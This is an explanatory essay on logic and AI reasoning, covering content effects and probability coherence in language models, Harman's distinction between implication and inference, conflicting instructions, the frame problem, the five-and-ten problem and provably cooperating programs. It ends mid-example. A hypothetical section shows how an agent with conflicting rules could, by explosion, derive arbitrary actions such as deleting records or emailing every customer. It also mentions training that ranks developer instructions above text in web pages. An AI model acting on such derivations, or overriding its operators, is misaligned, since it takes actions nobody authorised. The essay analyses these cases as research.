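"All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore whales walk." This argument is valid, because the conclusion would have to be true if both premises were. Many people reject it anyway, since they know that whales don't walk. They also tend to accept invalid arguments with true conclusions, such as "All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers." Psychologists call this tendency to reason better when the logic agrees with what we already believe a *content effect*.

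In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues looked for the same effect in language models, including GPT-3.5 and several versions of Google's PaLM 2. They wrote new problems that could not have appeared in the models' training data, and gave them to both the models and people. The study appeared in a journal in 2024 as *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*.

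On three-line arguments like the one about whales, both people and models tended to call an argument valid if its conclusion was believable, whether or not it was. When the conclusion was unbelievable, most of them based their answers more on the logic. On very easy problems ("If puddles are bigger than seas, then ..."), content made almost no difference to accuracy.

They also used the Wason selection task, in which four cards show D, F, 3 and 7. The solver must work out which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 3 could. Most people choose D and 3. They do far better if the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16". Several of the models also did better with realistic rules. *How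 Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) recounts later work that found similar effects with other rules of inference.

Those models are all old now, and the strongest newer systems show almost none of this bias on simple arguments. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms, half of them with nonsense words ("All blargs are zimons"). Its measure of bias was accuracy where logic and belief agree minus accuracy where they conflict. For the best four models, the difference was less than two percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 100 per cent where logic and belief agree and 99.2 per cent where they conflict. At the other end of the range, the small model Llama 3.2 3B had a difference of 46.9 points.

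The large differences are weaker evidence of belief bias than they look, because a model can produce one just by favouring the answer "incorrect". Poddar and colleagues count conclusions in nonsense words as unbelievable, which puts 122 of the 160 syllogisms in that class. Their counts imply that a program that answered "incorrect" every time, without reading anything, would be right in 78 per cent of the cases where logic and belief agree and 26 per cent of those where they conflict, a "belief bias" of 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B accepted only 16 per cent of the valid arguments, so a general tendency to answer "incorrect" may explain much of its result. The near-zero differences of the top models don't have this problem, because those models got almost everything right.

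*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models prompted to reason step by step often showed the same bias as when they answered directly. One model accepted "No birds are cows" as a valid conclusion from premises that did not support it, after a chain of thought that looked logical. Training a model to reason does not always help either. In the test by Poddar and colleagues, the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next 80B accepted only 43 per cent of the valid arguments and did worse overall than the non-reasoning version.

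One remedy for small models resembles the use of Lean in mathematics. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a competition in which entrants judged 960 syllogisms and lost points for any content effect. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) presents an entry built on a 4-billion-parameter model that reasoned poorly and showed a strong content effect. Its designers had the model translate each argument into symbols and used a logic program to reach the verdict. The verdict then depends only on the symbols, though the translation can still be wrong.

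### Too logical for ordinary talk

Reasoning models can also follow logic where ordinary people would not. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) collected 200 short arguments of ten kinds, including some for which textbook logic and everyday judgment give different answers. One has the premise that 2 + 2 is not 5 and the conclusion that if 2 + 2 is 5, a blue car is standing outside. The argument is valid in classical logic, where "if A then B" counts as true whenever A is false, but hardly anyone would accept it in ordinary life.

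The four reasoning models tested accepted it almost every time. On arguments where logic and everyday judgment agree, the same models were nearly perfect. Where the two differ, ordinary models told to think step by step often came closer to everyday judgment than reasoning models did, even when both were built from the same base model. Telling the reasoning models to use common sense helped only partly. Even then, OpenAI's two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, gave the textbook answer about as often as the everyday one.

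These answers are correct by the standards of a logic course. Ozeki and colleagues based their idea of everyday judgment on the literature and on annotators with a background in logic, so a survey might give somewhat different labels. Still, the result complicates the claim that mathematical skill makes a model reason well everywhere. A guest told "You may have cake or fruit" can normally infer that cake is allowed. Standard formal systems don't permit that inference, so understanding the sentence requires knowing when the textbook rule is the wrong one to use.

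### Biases outside logic puzzles

The evidence is weaker and more mixed for everyday judgments, which, unlike syllogisms, often do not look like logic problems. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested six well-known biases with 30 short management scenarios, each in two versions that differed only in a detail irrelevant to the decision. For *anchoring*, for example, this detail is a number that pulls an estimate towards itself. The study compared reasoning models from four families with non-reasoning counterparts across 12,350 calls.

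The reasoning models were slightly more swayed by the irrelevant detail in every family, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Longer thinking did not reliably reduce bias. Of the six biases, only anchoring appeared in the same direction as in humans, and most of the others leaned the opposite way. Telling models to restate the numbers in the problem before answering reduced anchoring in all five anchoring scenarios, which extra thinking had not done, but five scenarios are too few to be sure of the effect.

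This is a small study by one author, and the models in it reasoned only briefly. GPT-5.1 used fewer than 120 tokens (word pieces) of reasoning on average, however many Kraishan allowed, so the study can't rule out that much longer reasoning would help. *DERELAB* (2026) examined a different problem, keeping an earlier conclusion when new evidence contradicts it. This occurred in 17 of 19 combinations of model and task, but switching on extended thinking suppressed it in one model, Qwen3-32B.

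A four-button experiment in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) suggests where longer thinking helps. The researchers told players that one button lights up red 90 per cent of the time and the other three 50 per cent. Each player pressed buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, then named the one they thought was the 90 per cent button. Players could fail by pressing uninformative buttons or by misreading the results, and the researchers measured the loss from each separately against a perfect player.

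Extended reasoning cut the loss from misreading evidence by 10.9 percentage points on average, but the loss from badly chosen button presses by only 3.0. Several models that reasoned at length drew conclusions from their evidence at least as well as people did, but every model chose its presses less well than the human players. This was true even of a model whose text the researchers measured, which wrote more when choosing a button than when giving its final answer. These results fit Minsky's view that logic helps more in testing an idea than in deciding what to try next.

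### Do a model's probabilities agree with one another?

Probability judgments offer a cleaner test, because the laws of probability say exactly how they must fit together. Suppose a newspaper reports that a factory will close, and a model has to judge from the paper's track record whether it is careful. Call "the paper is careful" z and "the factory will close" X. The *law of total probability* says that

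P(X) = P(z) × P(X | z) + P(not z) × P(X | not z),

where P(X | z) is the probability of X if z is true. Say the model gives the paper a 0.6 chance of being careful, and gives the closure a probability of 0.9 if the paper is careful and 0.2 if not. These answers imply 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. If the model answers 0.75 when someone asks directly whether the factory will close, it contradicts itself.

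Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven recent models this test. He measured the contradiction in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The log-odds are 1.10 for 0.75 and 0.49 for 0.62, so the gap in the example is 0.61. On this scale, a move from 1 to 2 per cent is about as large as one from 33 to 50 per cent. Near 50 per cent, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

Every model answered the same 1,590 prompts, each in a separate conversation so that it could not adjust its answers to match earlier ones. Potash built some problems from scratch, about news sources, faulty machines and batteries. For others he used claims that combine several linked statements, with invented names so that the models could not answer from memory. Some versions gave every probability as a number, and others used phrases such as "usually" or "most sources are careful".

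| Model | Average gap (log-odds) | Average gap (percentage points) | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 1,100 |

The two most consistent models are almost fully consistent, so being a language model does not prevent a system from having coherent probabilities. But consistency varies widely between models and between kinds of problem. On the problems built from scratch with every number given, no model's average gap exceeded 0.055. On the linked claims with verbal evidence, the gap reached 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5, and even GPT-6.1 Sol had a gap of 0.16.

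Verbal evidence alone does not explain this. Six of the seven models had gaps of about 0.1 or less on the faulty-machine problems worded without numbers. Some models also had trouble with linked claims even when the problem gave every number. Claude Haiku 5.5 had a gap of 0.38 on those problems, compared with 0.01 for GPT-6.1 Sol. All seven models can do the arithmetic when a problem looks like a calculation, and the difficulty comes when they have to set up the calculation themselves.

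One example used records of 300 batteries, which showed how many had kept their capacity after slow and after fast charging. Technicians had chosen the charging method partly by production line. Potash asked how likely a battery was to keep its capacity if someone charged it slowly regardless of its production line. DeepSeek V4-Pro answered 0.6735, which is the proportion that kept their capacity among the batteries technicians had charged slowly. The correct answer was 0.605, and the model had given every number needed to calculate it in its other replies.

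Thinking for longer made no detectable difference to consistency. The two most consistent models used the fewest tokens, but they differ from the others in many ways, so Potash also compared three wordings of the same question within each model. The wording that drew more reasoning was no more or less consistent. Comparing wordings also showed whether a model's contradictions were stable. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have the same average gap, but GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would remove much of the inconsistency. Gemini's contradictions tended to persist across wordings, and asking again would not remove them.

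A model's answers can also be consistent but wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the true probabilities by 0.34 log-odds on average, four times its internal gap. Part of that error comes from the verbal problems, where the "true" probability depends on the number the test assigned to a word like "usually". Still, in every model, the answers with the largest contradictions were also further from the truth, so a large gap is a useful sign that an answer is likely to be wrong when nobody knows the correct one. It is also a reason to be cautious about predicting a system's choices from beliefs inferred from its other answers.

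Potash's study is a single-author preprint that averages results over 90 problems, with models run at different reasoning settings. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found much worse results on a more basic task, in which models judged which conclusions follow from statements containing probability words. For example, if Ann and Bob will probably both come, then Ann will probably come. But if each will probably come, it does not follow that both probably will, since two events with a 60 per cent chance each can have as little as a 20 per cent chance of happening together. Many of the models did no better than chance, and most leaned towards "yes" or "no" whatever the question. These included families of small open-weight models, so the result is weak evidence about the systems at the top of Potash's table.

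### Mathematicians and other people

The idea that learning mathematics improves reasoning in general is much older than AI, and psychologists have tested it on people. Lampinen and colleagues cite research in which people with a mathematical education did better on the card puzzle with arbitrary letters and numbers, but fewer than half the answers from mathematics students and professional mathematicians were correct.

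Attridge and Inglis (2013), in *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills*, followed school students who had chosen to study either mathematics or English literature. The mathematics students' reasoning about "if" statements changed more, though nobody had taught them the logic of such statements. They moved towards treating "if A then B" as irrelevant when A is false, whereas the textbook reading treats it as true. On the students' reading, the argument about the blue car fails. So studying mathematics led these students away from the textbook rule, which the reasoning models tested by Ozeki and colleagues applied almost without exception.

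Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, found that many well-known biases, including anchoring and framing, were almost unrelated to people's cognitive ability. A few were related to it, including belief bias in syllogisms and errors on the card puzzle. The machine results look somewhat similar, since the strongest models have nearly lost their belief bias on syllogisms, while anchoring persisted in Kraishan's tests. One possible reason is that a syllogism is clearly a logic problem, whereas it isn't obvious that an irrelevant number in a business scenario could bias the answer. The resemblance is loose, because the machine studies used different models and very different measures.

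People can be excellent at mathematics and still misjudge a simple rule about cards, so skill in formal reasoning does not automatically carry over to all other reasoning. These human findings cannot show how far it carries over in a particular AI model, because developers can train a model directly on the kinds of judgment it gets wrong, and its training text may already contain the card puzzle and its solution. The best models already make fewer errors on syllogisms than most people, and GPT-6.1 Sol's probabilities agree with one another to within a couple of percentage points. But a user cannot infer from either result how the same model will handle a problem in which it has to notice for itself that logic applies.

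## What logic leaves undecided when a system has to act

A system with none of the weaknesses in the previous section would always notice when logic applies and never accept an invalid step, but nobody could predict its behaviour from its logic alone. A valid argument connects statements, and a system needs more than that to decide what to believe or do.

### Implication and inference

In *Logic and Reasoning* (1984), the philosopher Gilbert Harman distinguished implication from reasoning, two things people often confuse. Implication, which logicians study, is a relation between statements. For example, "p" and "if p then q" together imply "q", a pattern called *modus ponens*. Reasoning, as Harman uses the word, is a process in which someone changes their view, which can mean giving up old beliefs as well as adding new ones.

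Suppose a driver believes that the tank is full whenever the gauge reads full, and sees a full reading. These beliefs imply that the tank is full. But the driver has been on the road all day and the engine has just died, so the sensible response is to stop trusting the gauge. This doesn't violate modus ponens, which has no exceptions. Modus ponens only rules out the combination of a reliable gauge, a full reading and an empty tank, and is not a rule about what to believe.

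Most implications are also not worth drawing. *The Normative Status of Logic*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example that "I am wearing blue socks" implies "I am wearing blue socks or pigs can fly". There are infinitely many implications like this, and Harman thought it would be irrational for a finite mind to fill its memory with them.

He even allowed exceptions to the rule "Avoid inconsistency!" Someone who finds a contradiction in their beliefs but has no time to work out the best way to resolve it may do better to live with it and keep it isolated. Inconsistency sometimes even looks reasonable. Suppose a careful author makes 200 independent claims in a book, each with a 99 per cent chance of being true. The chance that all of them are true is 0.99^200, or about 13 per cent. The author has good reason to believe each claim and also to believe that the book contains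 a mistake, though these beliefs cannot all be true. Philosophers call this the preface paradox, because authors often apologise in their prefaces for any remaining errors.

In *Change in View* (1986), Harman gave logic a role in reasoning through the principle that if someone's beliefs immediately imply P, this can be a reason to believe P. But other reasons can outweigh it. His 1984 paper named two further influences on what people should believe. Conservatism means changing no more of one's view than necessary, and coherence was for him largely a matter of how well beliefs explain one another. Two flawless logicians could weigh these influences differently, so an observer would need to know how a logician weighs them to predict what it will believe after a surprise.

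### Achilles and the Tortoise

Lewis Carroll showed in 1895 that accepting premises is different from drawing a conclusion. In his *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a triangle are equal to the same thing. It does not accept the conclusion that the two sides are equal to each other, and it challenges Achilles to force it to by logic.

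Achilles asks the Tortoise to accept (C), "If A and B are true, Z must be true." The Tortoise agrees and Achilles writes it down, but the Tortoise still does not accept Z. Achilles then adds (D), "If A and B and C are true, Z must be true", and the same thing happens. When the narrator returns some months later, Achilles has written down about a thousand steps, with millions still to come.

A common reading of Lewis Carroll's story about Achilles and the Tortoise is that a rule of inference is different from a premise. Harman replied that accepting a rule would not help either if the Tortoise merely agreed to it and then did nothing. The Tortoise lacks a readiness to draw the conclusion. Harman thought every kind of inference requires this readiness, so he didn't think the story showed anything special about logic. The point also applies to computers. A program could store modus ponens as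 a sentence in its database and never infer anything, because some other part of the program has to carry out the step.

### Rules that connect logic with belief

Philosophers who want to save the link between logic and reasoning look for *bridge principles*, which connect a fact about implication with a claim about what someone should believe. John MacFarlane classified them in 2004. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his scheme yields eighteen possible principles, which differ in whether they impose an obligation, give a permission or merely supply a reason; whether they concern believing the conclusion or not disbelieving it; and how much of the sentence the "ought" covers.

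The scope of the "ought" matters most for the driver. Under one principle, if you believe the premises, you ought to believe the conclusion. This would oblige the driver to believe the tank is full. Even more oddly, John Broome pointed out, the principle implies that people ought to believe whatever they already believe, however carelessly they formed the belief, because every statement implies itself.

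A better version is that you ought not to believe the premises without also believing the conclusion. The driver can comply either by accepting that the tank is full or by giving up a belief about the gauge. This fits good reasoning much better, but it does so by leaving open which of the two the driver should do.

Both versions still require too much of a finite reasoner. The shortest proof of some interesting theorem might have more steps than there are protons in the visible universe, and nobody can have a duty to believe the theorem just because such a proof exists. Restricting the principle to implications the reasoner knows about solves this problem but not the preface paradox. MacFarlane accepted that the author in the paradox has two conflicting obligations, and others have weakened the "ought" to a reason that other reasons can outweigh.

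The disagreement may partly come from treating several questions as one. Steinberger (2018), in *Three ways in which logic might be normative*, distinguishes instructions a reasoner could follow from standards others could use to assess the reasoner. Logic works well as a standard. An auditor can use it to show that a system's beliefs are inconsistent without knowing which of them the system will drop.

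Some philosophers hold that logic is to thinking what the rules of chess are to chess, so someone who did not recognise its authority at all would not count as thinking. Even if they are right, logic would still leave a thinker many possible actions, just as the rules of chess leave a player twenty legal first moves.

### Two rules and one request

The same gap appears when a system has to obey instructions. Suppose a company gives its AI system two standing rules, "Do what the operator asks" and "Never delete records". The operator then asks it to delete last year's records.

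The system can prove that it cannot obey both rules. If it does what the operator asks, it deletes records, and if it never deletes records, it fails to do what the operator asks. Treated as statements about what happens, the two rules and the request form an inconsistent set, and any two of them imply that the remaining one is false:

- If the system obeys the operator and the operator has made the request, the system breaks the rule about records.
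- If the system keeps the rule about records and the operator has made the request, the system disobeys the operator.
- If the system keeps both rules, the operator never made the request.

All three arguments are valid. The evidence makes the last one silly when the request is there on the screen, but the logic doesn't favour obedience over keeping the records, or the reverse.

The company can settle the matter by giving the rule about records priority. The system can then prove that it should refuse, and its refusal is easy to predict. However, the company made that choice when it ranked the rules. The ranking may also lead to a bad answer in a case nobody thought of, such as when a privacy law requires the company to delete a former customer's data. Someone still has to decide whether moving a file to an archive counts as deleting it.

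Developers of language models also supply rankings, but by training rather than by adding a premise. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), researchers at OpenAI trained a model to put its developer's instructions above a user's, and a user's above any instructions in web pages and other outside text. Such a model does not derive its actions from the ranking by proof, so how firmly it follows the ranking depends on how well the training worked.

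The computer scientist John McCarthy introduced a predicate, SHOULD, so that a program could derive sentences such as SHOULD(WALK(I,CAR)) and act on them. Carl Hewitt objected in *Metacritique of Mcdermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986) that real preferences conflict. A company wants more profitability and more market share, but raising the price of a product tends to increase the first and reduce the second. So a program could derive from one small theory of the business that it should raise the price, and from another that it should not. Hewitt wrote that deduction provides no mechanism for resolving such conflicts, and that organisations resolve them by negotiation and debate.

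If the company can say how much profit a point of market share is worth, the conflict between the two can be settled by calculation, using a utility function, which is a numerical scale of how good each outcome is. But that figure can't be deduced from the facts about prices.

### What follows from a contradiction

In classical logic, a contradiction does more damage than leaving a question open, because every statement follows from it. Suppose a program has derived both "I should delete the records" and "It is not the case that I should delete the records". It can then continue as follows.

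1. I should delete the records.
2. So either I should delete the records or I should email every customer. (An "or" statement is true if at least one part is true.)
3. But it is not the case that I should delete the records.
4. So I should email every customer.

Any conclusion follows from contradictory premises, a principle logicians call *explosion*. This is because an argument is invalid only if its premises could all be true while its conclusion was false, and contradictory premises can never all be true.

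If an agent did whatever it could prove it should do, a single conflict between its rules would let it prove, using only valid inferences, that it should take any given action and also that it should not. Its behaviour would then depend on which proof its search reached first.

*Paraconsistent* logics block this result. In one that Graham Priest published in 1979, a statement can be both true and false. Suppose "I should delete the records" is both, and "I should email every customer" is simply false. Then lines 1, 2 and 3 are all at least true, while line 4 is false, so the step to line 4 is no longer valid. Another approach takes the largest consistent groups of the inconsistent statements and accepts only what follows from every group. An unrelated rule, such as "Back up the database every night", still follows, but no verdict on deleting the records does.

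So these logics confine the damage, which would be valuable in a system with thousands of rules, but they do not settle whether to delete. Other non-classical logics can do so by letting some rules override others, if someone supplies the priorities.

Philosophers disagree about whether explosion is a reason to abandon classical logic. People who discover a contradiction in their beliefs do not go on to believe everything, and it would be absurd if they did. If implication and inference are as separate as Harman thought, this is no objection to classical logic, because classical logic does not require people to believe everything their beliefs imply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Normative Status of Logic*, Steinberger used this kind of reasoning in 2016 against an influential argument for paraconsistent logic. Tanaka, by contrast, argues that anyone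 who rejects explosion should also reject Harman's separation of logic from reasoning, and that the separation is wrong.

What a machine does when its instructions conflict depends partly on how its builders have connected what it can prove to what it does. A language model does not act on everything its instructions imply, so two conflicting instructions will not make it do just anything. But an observer has to look at its training or test it to find out which instruction it will follow.

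### Plans that come out of proofs

Early AI researchers built systems that derived their actions from proofs. The clearest example is the planner Cordell Green described in *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving* (1969). Green stated a problem in logic, used a theorem prover to check whether the goal was achievable, and extracted the plan from the proof.

Suppose a robot is in room A and has to get to room B. Its program starts with two axioms. The first is that the robot is in A in the initial situation. The second is that if the robot is in A in any situation, then it is in B in the situation that results from moving from A to B. The program then tries to prove that there is a situation in which the robot is in B. To do so, it has to find one, which here is "the result of moving from A to B in the initial situation", and that expression is the plan. With more rooms and more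 axioms, the expression becomes a sequence of actions.

If the axioms are true, this plan will work, which is an advantage over a guess. But suppose the robot can get to B through the kitchen or through the hall. Both plans are provable, and a program that stops at its first proof will return whichever it finds first. That can depend on the order in which the programmer typed the axioms. Green could have asked for the shortest plan instead, but somebody would have to supply that preference too.

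Anyone with the program could still predict its choice by running it, but the prediction would rest on the search procedure, since the same axioms with a different search could give the other plan. Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, argued that deduction can test a step but cannot generate or rank candidate plans, which is much the same point Minsky had made about thinking. Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, added that even the choice of what to deduce depends on what an agent wants. A program can judge whether an inference is worth making only if it has some expectation of where the inference will lead and how much that matters. Two agents with identical beliefs could therefore be "competent or comatose", depending on their motivations.

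### The frame problem

Planning by proof had another difficulty, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the *frame problem* in 1969. If the robot carries a red box from A to B, a person would assume that the box is still red and that the open kitchen door is still open. But the axiom about carrying covers only where the box ends up, so a prover that uses only what the axioms imply cannot conclude that the box is still red or the door still open.

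The obvious remedy is to add an axiom for each property that an action leaves unchanged. With 20 actions and 50 properties of the world, that could take close to 1,000 axioms.

People seem to use a general assumption that things stay as they are unless something changes them. Classical logic doesn't allow such an assumption, because a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added. Researchers therefore developed *non-monotonic* logics, in which new information can cancel a conclusion. Doyle describes the default assumptions in these systems as preferences for assuming one thing rather than another.

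Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott soon found a simple story that the logics of the time could not handle. Fred is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits for a while and then shoots at Fred. Everyone expects Fred to die. That outcome makes one exception to the default that things stay as they were, since Fred stops being alive. But in another version, the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and Fred survives. This also makes only one exception. The logics accepted both versions and gave no reason to prefer the sensible one, because their defaults conflicted, much like the company's two rules.

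McCarthy's *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986) report that his group had already produced two formalisms that solved the problem by giving earlier events suitable priority. In 1991, Raymond Reiter published a compact solution to the frame problem for many planning domains. Its main assumption is that the programmer has listed everything that can change a given property. If the list is complete, the program can infer that nothing else changes it. Logic can therefore handle the frame problem in this technical form, but the solutions depend on someone supplying an ordering or a complete list. In an open-ended situation, nobody may be able to supply either.

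### McDermott's critique and the replies

McDermott worked in the logical tradition before giving up on it. In *A critique of pure reason*, McDermott (1987) traces the project he was criticising to Hayes's 1978 proposal that researchers write down commonsense knowledge in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", without first having to build programs that used it. Bobrow and Stefik quote one of McDermott's examples, whether a paper clip could serve as a key chain. A person answers by drawing on what they know about shapes, holes and bending wire. Supporters of the project hoped that deduction would combine all this knowledge if it was written in one logical language.

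This hope depends on much of thinking being deduction, which McDermott had come to doubt. One of his examples was inferring why a soda cup is empty. Someone may have drunk the soda, or it may have spilled, and neither can be deduced from the empty cup. He also denied that people prove their plans will work before acting on them.

McDermott then considered six defences of the logical approach and found them all inadequate. One was to add a "meta-theory", a set of higher-level rules about how to use the facts. McDermott thought that if there were no limits on what these rules could do, "we might as well admit that we are programming after all".

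In his notes, McCarthy conceded part of this. He wrote that the inference about the soda cup includes something besides deduction, but that deduction is an essential part of it. He thought McDermott was wrong about plans, since people working within a model of a situation do something very like proving that a plan will work. They also need other kinds of reasoning to come up with the model and to check that it fits the world closely enough.

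In McCarthy's example, someone drops a barometer from a roof, times its fall, and calculates the height of the building from the formula s = ½gt². A fall of three seconds gives about 44 metres. The calculation has one right answer, but choosing the formula and deciding what to time take common sense. A system that applied the same formula to a barometer on a parachute would get the wrong height, even if its arithmetic were flawless.

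McCarthy thought none of this counted against logic as the main tool. He called it the only game in town and bet that anyone who devised another way to express commonsense knowledge would reintroduce most of logic. Bobrow and Stefik, of the research centre Xerox PARC, thought McDermott had not gone far enough. They wanted to use logic to show how a line of reasoning soundly reaches its result, and other methods to find that reasoning.

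Their division of labour resembles the one between language models and Lean. McCarthy's bet looks doubtful today, because language models answer questions about paper clips although nobody wrote that knowledge down in logic. But he and his critics agreed that even a flawless reasoner would need something besides deduction to get from its knowledge to a sensible action. They disagreed about how much of that extra part could be expressed in logic.

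### Five dollars or ten

So far, logic has left a choice open, but in the *five-and-ten problem* a program reasons without error about a choice that should be easy and still chooses wrongly. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant discuss the problem in *Embedded Agency* (2019), which is about agents that are part of the world they reason about.

A program can take either a 5-dollar or a 10-dollar bill, and it is designed to get as much money as possible. It has access to its own code and the rules of the situation. Before acting, it searches for a proof of a statement of the form "If I take the 5, I get x dollars, and if I take the 10, I get y dollars." If it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

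This looks safe, since taking the 10 obviously gives 10 dollars. The trouble comes from the classical reading of "if" statements, which makes them true whenever the "if" part is false, as in the earlier argument about the blue car. Now consider this statement, which we can call S:

"If I take the 5, I get 5 dollars, and if I take the 10, I get 0 dollars."

1. Suppose a proof of S exists and the program finds it.
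2. Since 5 is larger than 0, the program takes the 5.
3. It gets 5 dollars, so the first half of S is true. It does not take the 10, so the second half is true as well, because its "if" part is false.
4. Therefore, if S is provable, S is true.

The argument so far only shows what would happen if there were a proof. But the same four steps also work inside the program's proof system, and a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 then implies that the proof exists.

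*Löb's theorem* applies to any formal system with enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs. If such a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", then it can prove S. A consistent system can therefore prove this conditional only for statements it can prove anyway. This is surprising, because the conditional sounds like something a trustworthy system should be able to prove for every statement.

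The proof uses a self-referential statement L, of a kind Kurt Gödel had shown how to construct. L amounts to "If L is provable, then S is true." Suppose L is provable. Then the system can also prove that L is provable, and from these two facts it can prove S. So if L is provable, S is provable. By assumption, if S is provable, S is true. Therefore, if L is provable, S is true. This conclusion is equivalent to L, so the system has proved L. Since L is provable, S follows.

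The program therefore finds a proof of S, takes the 5 and leaves the 10. (A real program has limited search time, which must be long enough for it to find the proof.) S is true, and every step of its proof is valid. The statement about the 10 dollars is true only because the program does not take them, and the program does not take them because it has proved the statement.

The mistake is in the program's design. To compare two options, the program must work out what would happen if it took each one, and the classical "if" does not express that. Researchers have proposed several fixes.

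One fix is called "playing chicken with the universe". The program first looks for a proof that it will not take the 10, and if it finds one, it immediately takes the 10. Suppose the proof system could still prove that taking the 10 gives 0 dollars. It can also prove, from the rules of the situation, that taking the 10 gives 10 dollars. Both can be true only if the program does not take the 10, so the system could prove that too. The program would then take the 10, which would make the proven statement false. So if the system never proves anything false, it cannot prove that taking the 10 gives 0 dollars, and the problem disappears. This works in theory, for programs with enough time to find every relevant proof, but the program has to follow a rule that has nothing to do with money.

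Another repair is to make the program occasionally choose at random, so that it can never be certain that it will not take the 10. But a random action can have different results from a deliberate one. A driver who turns the wheel at random may crash, though turning it to take an exit is safe. A program that learned from the random turns would avoid exits.

The most direct fix would be to replace the classical "if" with a better account of what would have happened otherwise. For ordinary causes, treating the action as though someone had set it from outside often works. Finding such an account is much harder when the program reasons about its own code, because "this program takes the 10" may be mathematically false, and there is no agreed way to say what would follow if a mathematical falsehood were true. Demski and Garrabrant treat this as an open problem.

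The five-and-ten problem is a counterexample to the general claim that faultless logic and a clear goal are enough for a sensible choice. It can't be used to predict how current systems behave, because no language model chooses by searching for proofs like this.

### Two programs that provably cooperate

In a suitable setting, Löb's theorem has the opposite effect and makes the behaviour of formal reasoners both sensible and predictable. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, considers programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, after reading each other's source code. Each program does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other.

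An older idea was a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. This works, but one extra space in the opponent's code prevents cooperation. Another idea is to simulate the opponent. But if the opponent is also a simulator, each program has to simulate the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes.

The paper's *FairBot* cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise it betrays its opponent. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other. Let S be the statement that both cooperate. If S is provable, each FairBot finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate and S is true. The proof system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove S, and both programs find that proof.

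As in the five-and-ten problem, a statement becomes true because a program has found a proof of it. But the designers of FairBot chose a rule under which this leads to a good outcome.

FairBot also never cooperates with a program that betrays it, as long as its proof system proves nothing false. Two FairBots cooperate even if different people wrote them in different ways, because the argument depends on what the code does rather than how it looks. An observer can know the result without running the programs, since the proof that makes them cooperate is also a prediction of what they will do. A computer can work out the result of any match between programs in the class that Barasz and colleagues study.

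However, this result requires each program to have the other's complete source code and to be able to rely on that being the code that runs. It applies only to programs whose choice depends on what they can prove about the opponent. The original result also assumes unlimited time to search for proofs, but Andrew Critch showed in 2016 that the programs still cooperate under a time limit if the limit is large enough. Two language models would not meet these conditions even if each could read all of the other's internal numbers, because nobody knows how to turn those numbers into a proof of what a model will do in a negotiation.

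Even within this class, logic does not determine behaviour. FairBot cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, because it can easily prove that this opponent will cooperate. The same paper describes PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would betray a program that always betrays. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but it betrays the program that cooperates with everyone. Both bots reason correctly about that opponent, but they treat it differently because their designers gave them different conditions for cooperating.

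## Does better reasoning make preferences consistent?

Agents can reason logically and still want very different things, but many people argue that a good reasoner's choices must at least be consistent with each other, because conflicting choices would lose it things it wants and it would notice the loss. An agent whose choices are consistent in the right way acts as if it were maximising a single number. If this argument is right, the third of the five claims is true, and an observer knows something about every capable system before seeing it act.

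### Three swaps

An agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay 1 dollar to swap a drink for one it prefers. It starts with a coffee.

1. It pays 1 dollar to swap the coffee for a tea.
2. It pays 1 dollar to swap the tea for a juice.
3. It pays 1 dollar to swap the juice for a coffee.

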